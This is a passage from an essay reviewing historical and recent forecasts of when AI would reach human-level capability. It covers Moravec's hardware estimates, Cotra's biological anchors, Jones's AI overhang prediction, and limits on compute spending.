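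Memory capacity fell far behind computing speed. Moravec expected a computer to need one byte of memory for each instruction per second, a ratio that had held throughout the history of computing. By that ratio, an H100 should have about 990 terabytes of memory, but it has 80 gigabytes.

Supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to build one artificial human. Between 1960 and 1990, he wrote, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, while the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because researchers had to work with ever cheaper machines. This explanation fits AlexNet, which used two gaming cards, much better than GPT-3, which used a large cluster. At AlexNet's budget and the 2.46-year doubling time, GPT-3's training compute would not have become affordable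 until about 2059.

Moravec foresaw that training would need more powerful computers than running the trained system. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, that would process large training sets and copy the results into every robot. A machine a thousand times faster than his estimate of the brain's speed could train GPT-3 in 36 days, but it would need about 32 years to perform the 10²⁶ FLOP of training for a frontier model of 2026.

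### A moving target

Moravec had made such forecasts since the 1970s, and he listed them himself in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

| Forecast made | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
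| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

The first two dates depended on a huge public effort that never came, but supercomputers still reached a trillion operations per second by 1998, as the second forecast required. By then Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain a hundredfold, first by studying the retina and then by scaling up from the retina's volume instead of its neuron count. People who cite him today usually cite the 1998 version, which makes his method look more reliable than the full list of forecasts does.

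Others thought even 10¹⁴ was too low. In the journal's published discussion of the paper, Anders Sandberg estimated that the brain's cortex has 10¹⁴ links between small groups of neurons, each carrying about 100 signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ signals a second. Going from 10¹² to 10¹⁶ takes 13.3 doublings, which delays the predicted date by 20 years if computers double in power every 18 months, and by 33 years at the rate later measured for GPUs.

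The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available to anyone. If it depended on the typical one, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a simple numerical model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become fast enough. If the same budget goes to ten researchers, each gets a computer a hundred times as powerful, and the hardware is fast enough by year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

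Hanson also pointed out that many researchers had avoided the fields in which progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields seemed limited by computing. These researchers worked instead on problems they thought depended on how much a program knew. Moravec replied that intelligence needs vast computing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge, both of which large language models later needed.

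### Kurzweil and Legg

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil used an estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second for the brain and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2020. The gaming card of 2020 fell short by a factor of 80, even on its tensor cores. Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and MIT FutureTech counts that as already done. Because this ability arrived early even though cheap hardware was late, it isn't evidence for the reasoning behind his hardware prediction. In a 2022 review, Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, and found both the results and the reasoning generally wrong, as he recalls in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*

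In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, started his forecast from the speeds of the world's fastest computers over fifty years. According to a summary in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), he expected machines with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to be commonplace by 2020 and human-level AI to arrive around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036. His hardware forecast was too optimistic, because Frontier, the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard Linpack test, did so in 2022.

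Besides hardware trends, Legg cited recent progress in neuroscience as a big influence, in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Is the brain a reasonable AGI design?* He also argued that faster computers make the design problem easier, because researchers can search through more programs and accept a less efficient one. This argument has held up better than the one from neuroscience, since large language models have benefited more from computing power.

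Shane Legg has kept to 2028, the date he gave in 2009 for "human-level AI". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now uses that date for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years later. Whether his 2009 forecast proves right may depend on which of the two counts as human-level AI.

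In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) also compared computers with the brain and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, which ends around 2033.

### Biological anchors

Moravec asked how fast a computer must run to do the brain's work. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system to do that work, which is closer to how developers build AI. Her report used several biology-based guesses at this amount, called anchors. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and estimated when developers could afford that much computing, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods.

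The forecast was for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra reports that the forecast gave about a 15% chance of such AI by 2036 and a median arrival date of about 2050. Most forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to underestimating the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computing with improvements in methods. The review draws on a report card by John Crox, which compared data from Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

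A simple calculation gives an idea of what that does. The review describes the distance from GPT-3 to the target as about twelve orders of magnitude, so the waiting time from 2020 is

12/log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

12/log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

That is the difference between about 2042 and about 2032. Growth isn't constant in the published models, so their dates differ somewhat. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

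Both forecasters came close on the price of computing and on companies' willingness to spend. They left out the growing length of training runs, but their larger error was assuming that better methods would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the measured figure was 200%. That error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in doublings. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, which implies about 68% a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can tune their methods directly to an existing test, but not to a task that no system can yet do. She wrote that she had spent less time on her estimate than on any other main part of the model.

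The corrected date of 2030 matches current opinion, but it is too early to tell whether it is right. It also depends on data that nobody had in 2020. The original model put the probability of a date as early as today's median at under 10%. In 2022 the researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of progress in methods.

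### A hundred times GPT-3

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (July 2020), Andy Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger "with timelines measured in months", and he later said he meant 18 months at most. His reason was that large companies could easily fund them. He put the computing cost of GPT-3 at $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent around $100 billion a year on research and equipment.

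A hundred times GPT-3's training compute is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The first two rows below use C = 6ND with the developers' published parameter (N) and token (D) counts. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 come from Epoch AI. The 2024 figure comes from a forecast that Cleo Nardo lists as correct in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026).

| Model | Published | Months after Jones's post | Training compute, FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 |
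|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 15 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 3 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 21 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 32 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
| Largest run of 2024 | 2024 | 41 to 53 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 160 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 60 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 |

The hundredfold increase took about four years. Jones was right that companies would pay for it and that the technical obstacles he listed, such as linking hundreds of thousands of GPUs, would not stop them. But his 18-month timeline required 21-fold growth a year. Extending the trend of about fivefold a year would have given a forecast of just under three years, which was much closer.

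Nine months after his post, Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears". He had assumed that other people would react to GPT-3 as strongly as he did, and persuading the people with budgets proved much harder than he had expected. Gwern Branwen, a writer who replied to the original post, had already offered a reason. He thought that Google's researchers preferred practical projects, that DeepMind expected to build intelligence piece by piece using the brain as a model, and that neither believed size alone would be enough.

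### Recent forecasts

Forecasters of the last two years have instead mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

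| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, median: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

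Todd blames his misses on two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a very fast takeover of AI research by AI systems. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Because the 18 months were a single stretch of unusually fast progress, anyone who expected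 less would have been wrong on many questions at once, and those misses were not independent.

### When spending can't outgrow the economy

Jones and Cotra both assumed that spending could keep growing for some time, and so far it has. MIT FutureTech considers what happens when it can't, and warns that a training run would cost more than the world's yearly output by 2040. This holds even with a corrected growth rate. If the cost starts at $105 million in 2026 and grows 3.5-fold a year, it passes a world economy of about $130 trillion in 2037.

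MIT FutureTech describes three possible futures. In the first, transformative AI needs only a few more orders of magnitude of investment, and companies get there before their investors lose patience. In the second, it doesn't arrive soon and spending slows to match what AI earns, but that is still enough to drive progress faster than better chips alone would. In the third, the next breakthrough is many orders of magnitude away and bigger models don't pay for themselves, so developers have to wait decades for cheaper hardware.

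In the third future, the conditions that Moravec described would return. At fivefold growth a year, training compute increases tenfold in 17 months. With a fixed budget and chips whose price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a tenfold increase takes a little over eight years, and a thousandfold increase takes 25. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, the faster rate measured since 2023, a thousandfold increase still takes 17 years.

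The outcome depends largely on investors and customers, and forecasters have a worse record of predicting what they will do. Nardo argues that people who predicted AI well did so by expecting straight lines on graphs to continue, and that this method works much less well for politics and the economy.

The three futures also leave out better methods, the factor that Cotra underestimated. Some forecasters now expect AI itself to speed up the development of such methods. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, they all expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If they are right, slower growth in spending would not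 necessarily mean decades of waiting for chips. But AI systems doing research also need computing power for their experiments, so the supply of hardware would still limit their speed.
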